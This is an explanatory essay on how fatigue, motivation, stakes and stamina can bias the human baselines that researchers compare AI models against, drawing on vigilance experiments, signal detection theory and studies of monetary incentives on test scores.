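# How fatigue, stakes and stamina distort the human baselines used to judge AI

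## What a human baseline measures, and how a person's state can bias it

AI developers and researchers often judge a model by giving the same test to it and to a group of humans. Suppose the model gets 82% of the questions right and the humans get 78%. The human score is harder to interpret than the model's, which matters because most readers will take the gap to mean that the model is better than people at whatever the test covers. The model's score is fairly easy to interpret because it comes from one model under known settings and will be about the same if someone runs the test again next week. The human score comes from particular people on a particular day. They may have been specialists or students, on their tenth question or their two-hundredth, and working for a large bonus or a flat fee for turning up.

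A *human baseline* is a group of people's score or completion time on a test, such as this 78%, which researchers compare with an AI system's. The *target of the claim* is the human performance that the person making the comparison wants to describe, such as that of experts at their best or of office staff on an ordinary working day. A baseline that estimates one of these well may estimate the other badly. A *confound* is a difference between the two sides of a comparison, other than the one claimed, that could explain the result. For example, if the claim is that the model knows more chemistry than the people, but the people were sleepy, their sleepiness is a confound because it could have produced the four-point difference even if they knew as much chemistry as the model.

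Existing guidance on human baselines mostly concerns who took the test. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading AI benchmarks, asks benchmark makers to state a human score, explain how they measured it and say whether the people were average or expert. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) tells researchers to name the reference population. Both recommendations are sound, but the same expert can score quite differently on different days. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, comes closer to addressing this variation. It asks for any important differences between the AI's test and the humans' test, and for details of pay and bonuses.

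Some of the 22 points that the people missed may reflect errors in the answer key, which rest or money wouldn't fix. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave samples from nine published benchmarks to 117 paid online participants, who agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average. On a task about whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Inattention probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because agreement reached 88% on a set of simple ethical questions, and participants often reported high confidence in judgements that fell between the two official answers.

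### Fatigue, stakes and stamina

*Fatigue* is a temporary loss of performance or willingness that comes from earlier work, lack of sleep or the time of day. Unlike a lack of skill, it goes away with rest. For example, a translator who garbles a clause late at night and corrects it after sleeping already had the skill. Fatigue also differs from the effect of a time limit, which lowers rested people's scores too, mostly on questions they rush or never reach. A tired person can lose points even on questions with plenty of time left.

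Practice improves performance during the same session in which fatigue lowers it. By the fortieth question of a kind, people have learned the format and found some shortcuts. The *time-on-task effect*, the rise or fall in performance over a session, is the net result of both. So steady performance across a three-hour session doesn't prove that nobody got tired.

*Stakes* are what a person gains or loses by performing well or badly, in money, reputation or harm to others. A bonus will not teach participants the subject during the test, but it may persuade those who know some of it to check an answer before moving on. Low stakes can look like a time limit in the data, because an indifferent participant who is given an hour may leave after fifteen minutes with a score much like that of a keen participant who was given only fifteen minutes. Unlike practice, which needs repetition, stakes can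 also change behaviour from the next question onwards.

*Stamina* is a person's capacity to keep performance up over a long task. It differs between people, and training can improve it. Two equally skilled people may score the same in the first half hour and very differently in the third hour, a difference that a short time limit would hide. Practice with a test's format can improve performance throughout the test within minutes, whereas stamina training takes much longer and mainly slows the later decline. Whether stamina should count as part of skill depends partly on the test's purpose. It interferes with measuring skill in a three-hour set of one-minute puzzles, but it looks like part of being a good engineer in a job that takes eight hours of continuous thought.

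### What people can do and what they will do

Industrial psychologists faced a version of this problem decades ago, when they tried to predict how job applicants would behave once hired. Klehe and Latham (2008) recount in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* that the psychologist Lee Cronbach divided selection tests into two kinds. Tests of maximum performance measure how well people do at their best, so the tester encourages candidates to earn the highest score they can. Tests of typical performance investigate "not what the person can do but what he does".

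In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli applied the distinction between maximum and typical performance to work. On their account, people show maximum performance when they know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to try their hardest, and work for a short enough period to stay focused. They show typical performance when they are unaware of any evaluation, have not been told to do their best, and work over a long period. Sackett and colleagues treated these as ends of a continuum.

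A study of supermarket cashiers compared their typical and maximum performance. Typical performance was the average number of items scanned and the number of voided entries over ordinary shifts, while maximum performance was speed and accuracy during timed periods of observation. The two measures correlated only slightly, as summarised in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (Cascio and Aguinis, 2001), so knowing who was fastest when timed would have revealed rather little about who was fastest on an ordinary shift. The proposed explanation is that everyone is motivated to try when observed, so the remaining differences are mostly in ability, whereas on a normal shift some people choose to try harder than others.

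This finding is important for hiring, but a correlation describes only how people rank against each other. If every cashier were 20% slower on an ordinary day than under observation, the correlation would be perfect, but the observed average would still overstate ordinary speed. For a comparison with AI, the size of that drop in the average matters most, and there is less evidence about it. Klehe and Latham counted two laboratory experiments in which people performed better under maximum conditions, one in which they did not, and no earlier field study that had compared the averages. Sackett called the typical–maximum work his "biggest disappointment" because so few researchers had taken it up. The weak correlation is still relevant to baselines that rest on a handful of people, because the person who scores best in a short supervised test may not perform best in daily work.

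One of the two positive experiments, Klehe and Anderson's *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007), measured both output and effort. Students spent an hour and a half on a deliberately dull task, looking up product prices on the websites of two computer-hardware retailers. They worked alone, on computers with games and open internet access, while software recorded what they did. After about 45 minutes the experimenter came back, openly watched each student for five minutes, and left again. The figures below are for the 138 people whose data were usable.

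| | Alone, before the visit | Under observation | Alone, after the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Share of time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.54 | 10.63 | 7.87 |
| Efficiency of search strategy (higher is better) | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

Output under observation was about a third higher than before the visit and about a quarter higher than after it. People produced more because they spent more of their time on the job, not because they had learned more about computer hardware. The correlation between observed and unobserved output was .65 for the period before the visit and .49 for the period after it. These correlations are considerably higher than the cashiers', but still low enough that observed and unobserved output would rank people differently.

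Between the first and last periods, both unobserved, effort fell clearly, from 70% of the time on task to 59%, but output did not fall. This is probably because people had become better at searching. Their strategy scores were a little higher in the last period than in the first, although the rise was not statistically significant. Anyone who looked only at prices per minute would have concluded that ninety minutes of tedious work did no harm.

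This result generalizes only so far, because the participants were students doing a clerical task. The study also measured speed, in prices per minute, which slack effort directly reduces. A test that counts only correct answers, regardless of time, might show a smaller effect. Another eight students left early, complaining that the task was too strenuous or too boring, so the averages describe only those who stayed. In any long baseline study, if the people with the least stamina leave and the researchers drop their data, the baseline will overstate how well the group it was meant to measure performs.

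Human baselines for AI systems often sit in the middle of the continuum. Participants know they are being tested, which pushes them towards their maximum, but the session may be long, the reward small and the participants unsupervised. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) notes that online participants are more at risk of distraction, and recommends detecting it with attention checks and easy questions with known answers. These checks are useful, but they mainly catch people who have stopped paying attention. Someone who reads every question but gives it less thought than it needs will probably pass.

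### Performance and competence

Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) applies a related distinction from cognitive science to the study of AI. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they didn't know that unsupported objects fall. Yet when psychologists show them an object that seems to float with nothing under it, they stare longer than at an object resting on a surface. The usual interpretation is that babies know something about falling objects and drop things because their motor control is poor. On this interpretation, poor motor control is a "performance constraint" that stops them from showing what they know.

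Firestone argues that a comparison between humans and machines is fair only if it takes such constraints into account, and suggests three ways to do this. Researchers can place human limits on the machine, for example by passing an image classifier's input through a model of the human retina. They can also place machine limits on the humans. When people had to label strange noise patterns from a fixed list, as the classifier must, they chose the classifier's label more often than chance. Or researchers can give each side the version of the task that suits it, much as psychologists reward children with stickers and adults with money.

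Firestone's main concern was machine failures that look worse than they are. The argument can naturally be extended to tired or bored people, since Firestone lists limited attention and working memory among human constraints. A person who knows the answer but misses it in the fourth hour of a session has failed in performance, not competence. Cowley and colleagues, who build on Firestone's principles, point out that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without getting tired. Researchers cannot easily make a model tired, but they can keep human sessions short enough that tiredness has little effect.

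Even people's maximum performance can understate their competence. Rest and a good bonus will bring people closer to their best, but their working memory is still small. Most English speakers stumble over a sentence with several clauses nested inside one another, however alert they are, even though they know all the grammar it uses. A rested and well-paid baseline is therefore enough for a claim that a model *scores* higher than people at their best, but a claim that it *understands* something people don't needs more evidence.

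Excusing too many human errors can also distort the comparison. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Someone who attributes every human error to tiredness or boredom compares the model with an idealized human. Adjusting a baseline for fatigue requires evidence that fatigue lowered these participants' scores on this task.

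### When fatigue belongs in the baseline

Whether fatigue biases a comparison depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that AI beats experts at their best, a baseline from clinicians at the end of a night shift is too low, because their tiredness is a confound. But if the claim is that AI beats the night shift as actually staffed, the baseline should include that tiredness. Testing the same clinicians after a good sleep would then introduce a bias, by comparing the AI with a service that no patient receives at night. Cowley and colleagues likewise say that fatigue may be of interest if the goal is to see whether algorithms outdo people on highly fatiguing tasks, and that researchers should otherwise try to remove its unnecessary causes.

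Whether low effort biases a baseline also depends on what the baseline is meant to measure. Bored online workers on a low flat fee are a poor measure of what humans can do, but they are a good baseline for a company that pays such workers to label its data and wants to know whether a model would do it better.

The people tested do have to be in the right state, though. We learn little about a nurse who is tired after eleven hours on a ward from a student who is tired of a questionnaire, since the nurse has different training and stakes, and probably more stamina. Sometimes the state itself can also be changed. A hospital whose night staff perform worse than a model could buy the model or change the rota, and to choose between them it needs to know how the same staff would perform when rested. Cascio and Aguinis describe a similar mismatch in hiring, where selection tests usually measure maximum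 performance and later job ratings usually measure typical performance. They suspect that this partly explains why selection tests don't predict job performance better.

### The corrected gap

A little notation makes it easier to say when a person's state could change the verdict. Let *M* be the model's score and *H* the score of the human baseline, both in percentage points. The observed gap is

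*G* = *M* − *H*.

Now let *f* be the number of points that the people lost to fatigue, and *e* the number they lost to weak effort, in each case relative to the condition that the claim is about. In that condition the same people would have scored *H* + *f* + *e*. Subtracting this from *M* gives the corrected gap:

*G*\* = *G* − (*f* + *e*).

If the model is ahead, the verdict flips when *f* + *e* is larger than *G*. In the opening example the lead is four points, so anything above four would do it. A lead of thirty points is much safer, because it would take an extraordinary amount of tiredness or indifference to account for it. (For completion times, where lower is better, the signs need reversing.)

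Either term can be negative. If people gained more from practice during the session than they lost to tiredness, *f* is below zero, and they would have scored lower if tested fresh and unpractised. The term *e* is negative if the claim concerns people with a great deal to lose, and nerves would have made them perform worse than the relaxed baseline. It is also negative if the claim concerns typical performance but the people tested were trying harder than usual. In the price-search study, for example, a baseline from the five observed minutes would overstate what the same students did when alone. In all these cases the correction increases the model's lead, or shrinks the humans' lead if they were ahead.

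The formula corrects only for state, not for testing the wrong kind of people, errors in the answer key, or ordinary sampling error in *M* and *H*. It also adds fatigue and effort as separate quantities, which is a simplification because tired people often stop trying. An analyst who measures the two losses in separate experiments may therefore count some of the same points twice. In Klehe and Anderson's experiment, the students reached their highest output after 45 minutes of tedious work, as soon as someone came in to watch. Exhausted people could hardly have sped up on demand, so much of what looked like fatigue before the visit must have been unwillingness.

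The verdict depends only on the sum *f* + *e*, which researchers can estimate directly by testing a comparable group in the condition that the claim is about. They need to separate the two when they want to repair the baseline, because breaks and shorter sessions address fatigue, while weak effort may call for better pay or closer supervision.

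## Laboratory experiments on sustained attention

Since the 1940s, psychologists have tried to distinguish tired people from unwilling ones, mostly with tasks that anyone can do for a minute or two. Noticing that a pointer has jumped takes no expertise, so when people start missing jumps after half an hour, lack of knowledge can't be the cause. Nearly every error in such a task is a failure of performance rather than competence, so these experiments are a good way to study how much fatigue and weak effort can lower scores.

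### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why Royal Air Force radar operators were missing German submarines. He examined the operators' working conditions and then imitated them in a laboratory (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). In his "clock test", a six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface one step every second, and participants had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times every 20 minutes, according to Shalev (2022) in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*.

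Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between. Detections dropped steeply after the first 30 minutes and stayed low for the rest of the watch, but people who took the break recovered completely. Psychologists call this decline in the detection of rare signals over the course of a watch the *vigilance decrement*.

Mackworth also tried to revive people in the middle of a two-hour watch. One group had to listen for a telephone while watching, which made them worse overall. After an hour, a telephone message encouraged them to try harder, and their detections rose sharply. Another group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and knew to expect more signals at that point. They did no better than people without the display. Shalev treats the telephone call as a motivating message.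 Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, class it as an interruption, much like the break, and say that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Because the call both interrupted the watch and encouraged people to try harder, we can't tell from it whether they needed rest or motivation.

### Two ways to miss a signal

A person who misses more skips in the second hour may have become worse at telling a skip from an ordinary step, or more reluctant to report one. *Signal detection theory*, which researchers began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, distinguishes these possibilities. It assumes that each look gives the watcher some evidence for a signal. The amount varies even when there is no signal, but is higher on average when there is one. *Discrimination*, written *d*′, is the difference between the average with a signal and the average without one,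 measured in standard deviations. The *decision threshold*, or criterion, is how much evidence the watcher needs before saying "signal".

To calculate them, researchers use the hit rate (the share of signals that the watcher reports) and the false-alarm rate (the share of non-signals that the watcher reports by mistake). Let *z* convert a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Then

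*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

and the threshold is

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)],

which is positive for a watcher who is reluctant to report. Suppose a watcher begins with a hit rate of 84%, and an hour later the hit rate is 69%. Either change could have produced the fall:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
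| Later, with poorer discrimination | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| Later, with a stricter threshold | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |

The watcher misses 15 more signals in every hundred in both cases, but the effect on overall accuracy differs. If half the items are signals, poorer discrimination cuts accuracy from 84% to 69%, while the stricter threshold cuts it only to 81%. If only one item in a hundred is a signal, the stricter threshold raises accuracy to 93%, because almost all the items are non-signals and the watcher gets more of those right. A human baseline reported as percent correct could therefore rise even though people were catching fewer signals.

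People may adopt a stricter threshold for reporting signals even without fatigue, because they tend to expect too many signals at first and then learn how rare they are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies which suggested that this adjustment contributes a good deal to the fall in detections.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether discrimination or strictness usually changes. In the 1970s Parasuraman and Davies concluded that discrimination falls only when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered standard. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, covering 138 conditions from 42 studies, found falls in discrimination across a much wider range of tasks. But some of these falls may be an artefact. Many vigilance tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms. If people then become stricter, their hit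 rate drops but their false-alarm rate can hardly fall, so their calculated discrimination falls too.

Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to pick out words for four-legged creatures. For one group, they mixed in words for creatures without four legs, as lures to draw more false alarms. When they compared only the responses to targets and lures, the threshold had shifted but discrimination hadn't fallen. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real, but think it goes too far to rule out losses of discrimination in every kind of vigilance task.

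People can also miss a signal because they have stopped paying attention for a few seconds. These lapses reduce both hits and false alarms, so under the usual formulas they can look like a change in threshold, discrimination or both. Newer methods estimate lapses separately by plotting detections against signal strength. Hemmerich and colleagues report that the first such study found stricter thresholds, poorer discrimination and more lapses, whereas later studies found reliable evidence only for the changes in thresholds and lapses. A 2026 paper by McCarley and colleagues, which Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) cite in *Advances in vigilance research*, also found no change in discrimination. If this holds up, people late in a watch can mostly still tell signals from non-signals when they are paying attention.

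### What each explanation predicts about reward

The *resource-depletion* account holds that monitoring is hard work that drains a limited supply of attention, which only rest restores. Raising the reward should therefore not stop performance from declining, and might steepen the decline by making people use up the supply faster. The *mindlessness*, or underload, account holds that people's minds wander because the task is too dull, so a worthwhile reward should restore their attention.

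In the *opportunity-cost* account, which Kurzban and colleagues set out in 2013, people also withdraw their attention, but they do so because they weigh the task, not necessarily consciously, against whatever else they could be thinking about. The predicted decline therefore depends on how much they still have to gain. Someone who earns a few cents per item has less left to earn with every minute, so their attention should drift towards the end even if the total pay is generous. The decline should be smaller if the whole sum remains at stake until the last moment.

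Michael Esterman's group had already tried ordinary rewards in a 2014 study. Some participants could earn money for good performance, and others could affect how long the task lasted. Both incentives raised overall accuracy, but performance declined as steeply as it did without them. Depletion would explain this result, but so would opportunity cost, because less reward remained as the session went on.

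### Many small losses against one large one

Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) held the stakes constant in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*. Young adults from local universities watched black-and-white photographs that faded into one another about every 0.8 seconds. They had to press a button for cities, which made up nine in ten photographs, and not press it for mountains, which made up the rest. Participants began each task with $18, which they could keep if they did well.

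In the small-loss version, every press on a mountain cost 25 cents. In the large-loss version, participants lost money only if they pressed the button for one particular mountain, marked with a green outline, and that press cost them the entire $18. The experimenters said this mountain would appear at a random time, but it always appeared after ten minutes, so the full sum was at stake throughout the ten minutes they analysed.

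Each of four groups of 18 people did two tasks, and the pair of tasks or their order differed between groups. The table gives the average change in *d*′ per minute.

| Group | First task | Change per minute | Second task | Change per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small losses | −0.08 | Large loss | −0.01 |
| B | Large loss | −0.11 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| C | No reward | −0.11 | Large loss | 0.00 |
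| D | Large loss | −0.03 | Large loss | +0.02 |

The decline disappeared whenever the large-loss version came second. Practice alone can't explain this, because group B still declined when it did the small-loss version second. The results for people who did the large-loss version first are harder to interpret. Group B declined about as steeply on it as people with no reward, while group D showed no statistically significant decline, although both groups had done the same thing up to that point.

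Esterman and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar task may put extra demands on people, or that people can ration their attention sensibly only once they know how long and hard the task will be. They also note that group B started unusually well and so had more room to decline. With only 18 people in a group, chance may also have contributed.

The effect on overall accuracy was more consistent. Accuracy was higher in both paid versions than in the unrewarded task from 2014, and neither paid version was reliably better than the other. In group C, average *d*′ was 2.87 with no reward and 3.76 with $18 at stake. For someone with a balanced threshold, that would be a rise from about 92% correct to about 97%. Part of this gain probably came from practice, since the rewarded task came second. In group D, which faced the same reward twice, *d*′ rose from 3.05 to 3.36, although the change was not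 statistically significant.

The small-loss version is more familiar in human baselines, because a bonus for each correct answer works in much the same way. This evidence suggests that such a bonus would raise the average score without protecting performance on later items. The large loss did protect later performance, which is hard to reconcile with depletion alone. If ten minutes of watching had used up people's capacity for attention, the prospect of losing $18 shouldn't have restored it. Esterman and colleagues acknowledge that depletion might still set in later, since ten minutes is much shorter than a traditional vigilance session.

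### Raising the reward after two hours

Hopstaken, van der Linden and colleagues (2015), in *A multifaceted investigation of the link between mental fatigue and task disengagement*, had people work for two hours on an *n*-back task, in which a person sees a stream of items and says whether each one matches the item a set number of places earlier. Performance, pupil size and a brain response called the P3 all decreased over the two hours. All three went back up when the experimenters then increased the rewards.

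Hopstaken, van der Linden and colleagues (2016) found in *Shifts in attention during mental fatigue* that higher rewards restored performance even though participants still said they were very tired. The students in Klehe and Anderson's price-search study recovered similarly when they were observed.

Such a recovery shows that people had not been trying their hardest, but it does not rule out a loss from fatigue. By the end they had also had two hours of practice, which could hide such a loss. A better comparison group would be people who had practised just as much, then rested, and were working for the same higher reward. In the notation of the corrected gap, the rise in score when pay goes up estimates *e*, the points lost to weak effort, and any remaining shortfall against the rested group estimates *f*, the points lost to fatigue.

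Rewards may improve vigilance only briefly, as in work cited by Hemmerich and colleagues. In *Dissociation between mental fatigue and motivational state during prolonged mental activity*, Gergelyfi, Jacob and colleagues (2015) had volunteers solve Sudoku puzzles for two hours and varied the money on offer. They found that fatigue and motivation did not move together, which makes it harder to explain fatigue as just a loss of motivation.

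### Long sessions without a decline

Performance hardly declines in some long sessions. In *Strategy and Motivation, Rather Than Fatigue, Drive Age‐Related Differences in Sustained Attention*, Hanzal, Learmonth and colleagues (2026) tested 18 young adults (average age about 23) and 16 older adults (about 67). Participants clicked a mouse for every digit on a screen except 3 and 6. After about 45 minutes, both groups reported more fatigue and mind-wandering, but they made no more errors than at the start and responded slightly faster. The older group's discrimination fell slightly, but it had started much higher than the young group's.

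Self-reported fatigue is therefore a poor guide to changes in people's scores. The performance of Hopstaken's participants recovered while they still felt exhausted, and Hanzal's participants felt worse without making more mistakes.

The difference between the age groups was much larger than any change over time. Young adults clicked on 24% of the digits they should have ignored and older adults on 8%, but the older adults took about 570 milliseconds to respond, compared with 430 for the young. The groups balanced speed and accuracy differently from the first block. A model with a 15% error rate on this task would be more accurate than the young adults and less accurate than the older ones, and correcting for fatigue would not settle which comparison was right.

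Hanzal and colleagues added an unexpected ninth block, and before it they offered half of the participants a chance to win £50 for the best performance. People without the offer slowed down in that block and people with it did not, but the offer had no detectable effect on errors or *d*′. Little can be concluded from this, because performance had not generally declined before the prize was offered. A single £50 prize among fifteen or twenty people is also worth only about £3 to each of them on average. The breaks between blocks, which participants could end when they liked, may have helped keep performance steady, as Mackworth's half-hour break did.

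Most theorists now doubt that one explanation will cover all of these findings. Klein and Feltmate expect several mechanisms to operate at once, in proportions that vary with the task. Hemmerich and colleagues note that the familiar curve, a steep early drop and then a levelling off, describes group averages but fits few individuals well. Some evidence still supports the depletion account, since harder tasks often produce steeper declines and lack of sleep worsens the declines.

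Recent experiments have nonetheless strengthened the case for motivation. In their September 2026 introduction to a collection of new vigilance research, Lupiáñez and colleagues cite two studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both the drift of attention and the fall in performance. Feedback also seems to help, even though it provides no rest. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, discrimination fell over an 18-minute task by 1.09 standard deviations (of the individual changes) without feedback and by 0.40 with it. Willingness probably accounts for a good part of the decline in short laboratory tasks, but it may not account for all of it, since discrimination still fell with feedback.

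### From photographs to test questions

These findings apply most directly to AI systems that take over a monitoring job, such as watching a video feed for intruders. To set a human baseline for that job, researchers should test people for as long as a real shift, because a ten-minute sample from rested people could miss most of the decline. They should also report hits and false alarms separately.

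An exam-style benchmark differs from these tasks partly because people usually work through it at their own speed. Esterman's volunteers had less than a second for each photograph, so two seconds of daydreaming would make them miss two or three responses, whereas someone who drifts off during a chemistry question can read it again. Hemmerich and colleagues report that people do better on vigilance tasks when they control the pace, and they discuss the psychologist Peter Hancock's argument that the decrement results largely from forcing people to keep watch. They reply that similar declines appear in automated driving and military monitoring. That is a fair answer for jobs where people can't set their own pace, but it doesn't apply well to a test that lets them stop and think.

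The simplicity of the stimuli also limits how far these results apply to AI benchmarks. Everyone can tell a city from a mountain, so scores on that task depend almost entirely on attention. On a hard exam, people make many errors because they don't know the answer, which leaves less room for fatigue to lower the score. But a long chain of reasoning gives them more chances to slip. *Inattention over time-on-task* found that performance declined within about 20 minutes on a working-memory task, which is closer to reasoning than watching a pointer is, but this doesn't establish how large the loss would be on a benchmark. Money also may not improve reasoning as much as it improved performance on the photograph task.

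Rann and Almor (2025) warn in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* that practice is also more likely to hide an early decline when a task demands a lot of planning and control.

Finally, many of the volunteers are students with little reason to care about the result. Rann and Almor recruited psychology undergraduates for their first experiment and gave them course credit. Missing a target has almost no consequences for such a student, whereas a patient may die if a doctor misses a tumour. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a mammography study in which discrimination did not fall with time.

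## Experiments that change what test-takers stand to gain

A bored student and a worried doctor differ in much more than what they have to lose, so comparing their scores reveals little about the effect of stakes. A cleaner method is to give everyone the same test and offer a randomly chosen half more money for doing well. The two halves will be similar on average in knowledge, age and temperament, so any difference between their scores beyond what chance would produce must come from the offer. That difference estimates *e*, the loss from weak effort, at least for rewards of that size.

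Researchers usually express the difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores are spread. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations equals 1.5 percentage points.

### Modest payments and intelligence tests

For more than a decade, the best-known estimate of this effect came from *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth and colleagues, 2011), which combined randomised experiments that offered people material rewards for doing well on an intelligence test. Across 2,008 participants, the rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. That is almost ten points on the imagined benchmark, more than enough to reverse the model's four-point lead in the opening example.

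In one of the experiments, a 1978 study, the child psychologist Stephen Breuning reported that record albums, sports tickets and portable radios raised IQ scores. The US National Institute of Mental Health concluded in 1987 that he had fabricated results in other work, but the journal retracted the 1978 study only in December 2024. Duckworth and two coauthors then repeated their analysis without it and retracted their own paper, according to Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025). The effect was smaller and still statistically significant, but all four of their tests now showed strong signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often. After they adjusted for this bias, the estimate fell to 0.16 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. That would be about 2.4 points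 on the imagined benchmark, and the model would keep its lead.

Newer experiments agree better with the small figure. Bates and Gignac (2022) ran three randomised experiments with 1,201 people and found a combined effect of 0.17 standard deviations, or about 2.5 IQ points. None of the three experiments found a statistically significant effect alone, and larger payments did not raise scores more than smaller ones. In *A moderate financial incentive can increase effort*, 99 adults took a set of intelligence tests with and without a financial incentive. They reported trying harder for the money, but their scores did not detectably improve.

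*Is trying harder enough* (2025) describes two larger experiments, with 500 and 1,237 people hired through Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Everyone had three minutes for ten puzzles about folded paper. Half then learned they would earn an extra £2, more than the fee for the whole study, if they got at least one more puzzle right on a second version. The bonus raised the effort people said they would make, but that extra effort had no statistically significant effect on scores in either experiment.

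The paper's conclusion that effort has little or no effect on cognitive scores is stronger than the data allow. In the larger experiment, the estimated effect of effort was 0.27, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.62, so a useful gain remains possible. Participants also had little room to try harder. In the smaller experiment, people rated their effort on the first test at about 21 out of 25, before anyone had mentioned a bonus. The test was also short, and almost anyone can concentrate for three minutes. These experiments are therefore good evidence that a modest bonus adds little when willing adults take a short test, but weaker evidence about a long and tedious one.

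A preliminary study in the same paper, with 393 participants, suggests that questionnaires can be a poor measure of effort. Effort ratings given after a test had a correlation of .24 with scores, but ratings given beforehand had a correlation of only .03, probably because people who feel they did well conclude that they must have tried hard. If researchers drop participants who report low effort afterwards, they may be dropping people who found the test difficult, which would make the human baseline too high.

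### Pupils with no reason to try

Schoolchildren who sit a test for someone else's research may not be trying as hard as they can. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) ranks countries by how well their 15-year-olds do on a test that has no effect on the pupils' grades. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Success in Education*, gave 25 old PISA mathematics questions to tenth-grade pupils at two high schools in the United States and four in Shanghai. They surprised a random group with an offer of money that depended on their scores. The American pupils did substantially better when offered money, but the pupils in Shanghai, which has one of the top-scoring school systems, did not.

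Because the offer was a surprise, the paid pupils can't have studied harder for the test. Their unpaid classmates must have known some mathematics that they didn't bother to use. In a headline, The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, put the payment at $25 and suggested that it might have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in the world in mathematics. Andreas Schleicher, the official in charge of PISA, rejected the inference that a lack of payment distorts international comparisons. Six schools are weak evidence for a claim about world rankings, and the move to 19th place assumes that pupils in other countries would have gained nothing from the same offer.

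The contrast between the two groups is more useful for human baselines than the ranking is. If the same kind of offer can raise one group's scores a lot and another's not at all, we can't correct every unpaid baseline by adding the same number of points. The correction depends on how hard the test-takers were already trying.

*Experimental methods* (Gneezy, 2026) summarises several earlier reviews of incentive experiments, whose results are also mixed. One review of 74 studies most often found no change in average performance, although payment did bring answers closer to the best possible one. Another found that incentives improved performance in about half of the studies. In an experiment by Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, people who received a small payment to solve IQ questions did worse than those who received none. People may take a tiny reward as a sign that the task is unimportant, or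 they may start working for the money instead of out of curiosity and decide it isn't worth much effort. A benchmark bonus of a cent or two per answer could therefore be worse than no bonus.

### Very large rewards

Modest bonuses may do little because they are modest. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this on 1,236 college students in Nairobi, using four well-known reasoning errors. These included anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it, and base-rate neglect, in which people judge how likely something is without considering how common it is. Some students had no incentive, some could earn a standard laboratory payment, and some could earn a hundred times as much, more than a month's income.

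The students spent 40% longer on the questions when the stakes were very high, so the money made them work harder. Their answers improved only slightly or not at all. The largest improvements came from relying less on a first intuition, which extra time can help people do. But someone who doesn't know that base rates matter is unlikely to discover it by rereading the question. In Firestone's terms, most of these errors seem to be failures of competence, not performance.

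An exam-style benchmark is probably more like these questions than like watching for a rare signal, so these results are some of the best evidence that low pay has not badly depressed expert or student scores on hard reasoning. But if a high bonus makes people 40% slower and hardly more accurate, the well-paid humans will look worse in a comparison based on speed.

*Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2005) found that large rewards could also lower scores. Ariely, a behavioural economist, and three colleagues had 87 residents of a rural town in India play six games, one person at a time. Each person was randomly assigned a maximum prize of 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game. A "very good" result earned the full sum, a "good" one earned half, and anything lower earned nothing. The largest prize for a single game was close to a month's average spending per person in rural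 India.

| | Up to 4 rupees | Up to 40 rupees | Up to 400 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon (length of a sequence of lights repeated) | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Recalling the last three digits (correct out of 14) | 4.9 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Labyrinth (holes passed with a steel ball) | 5.9 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Dart Ball (hits out of 20) | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Roll-Up (hits out of 20) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Packing metal pieces into a frame (seconds, lower is better) | 202 | 186 | 236 |
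| Share of possible earnings, all games | 35% | 37% | 20% |

Raising the prize from 4 to 40 rupees made no reliable difference to the overall share of the available money that people won, but raising it to 400 nearly halved that share. Payment depended on reaching a threshold, so the drop in earnings overstates the drop in performance. In Simon, the average sequence shrank by a fifth, from 6.5 lights to 5.2, while the share of people who reached the "very good" level of eight lights fell from 32% to 3.5%. A benchmark that reports average scores would show the smaller change. Dart Ball showed no clear decline. Each group had only about 29 people.

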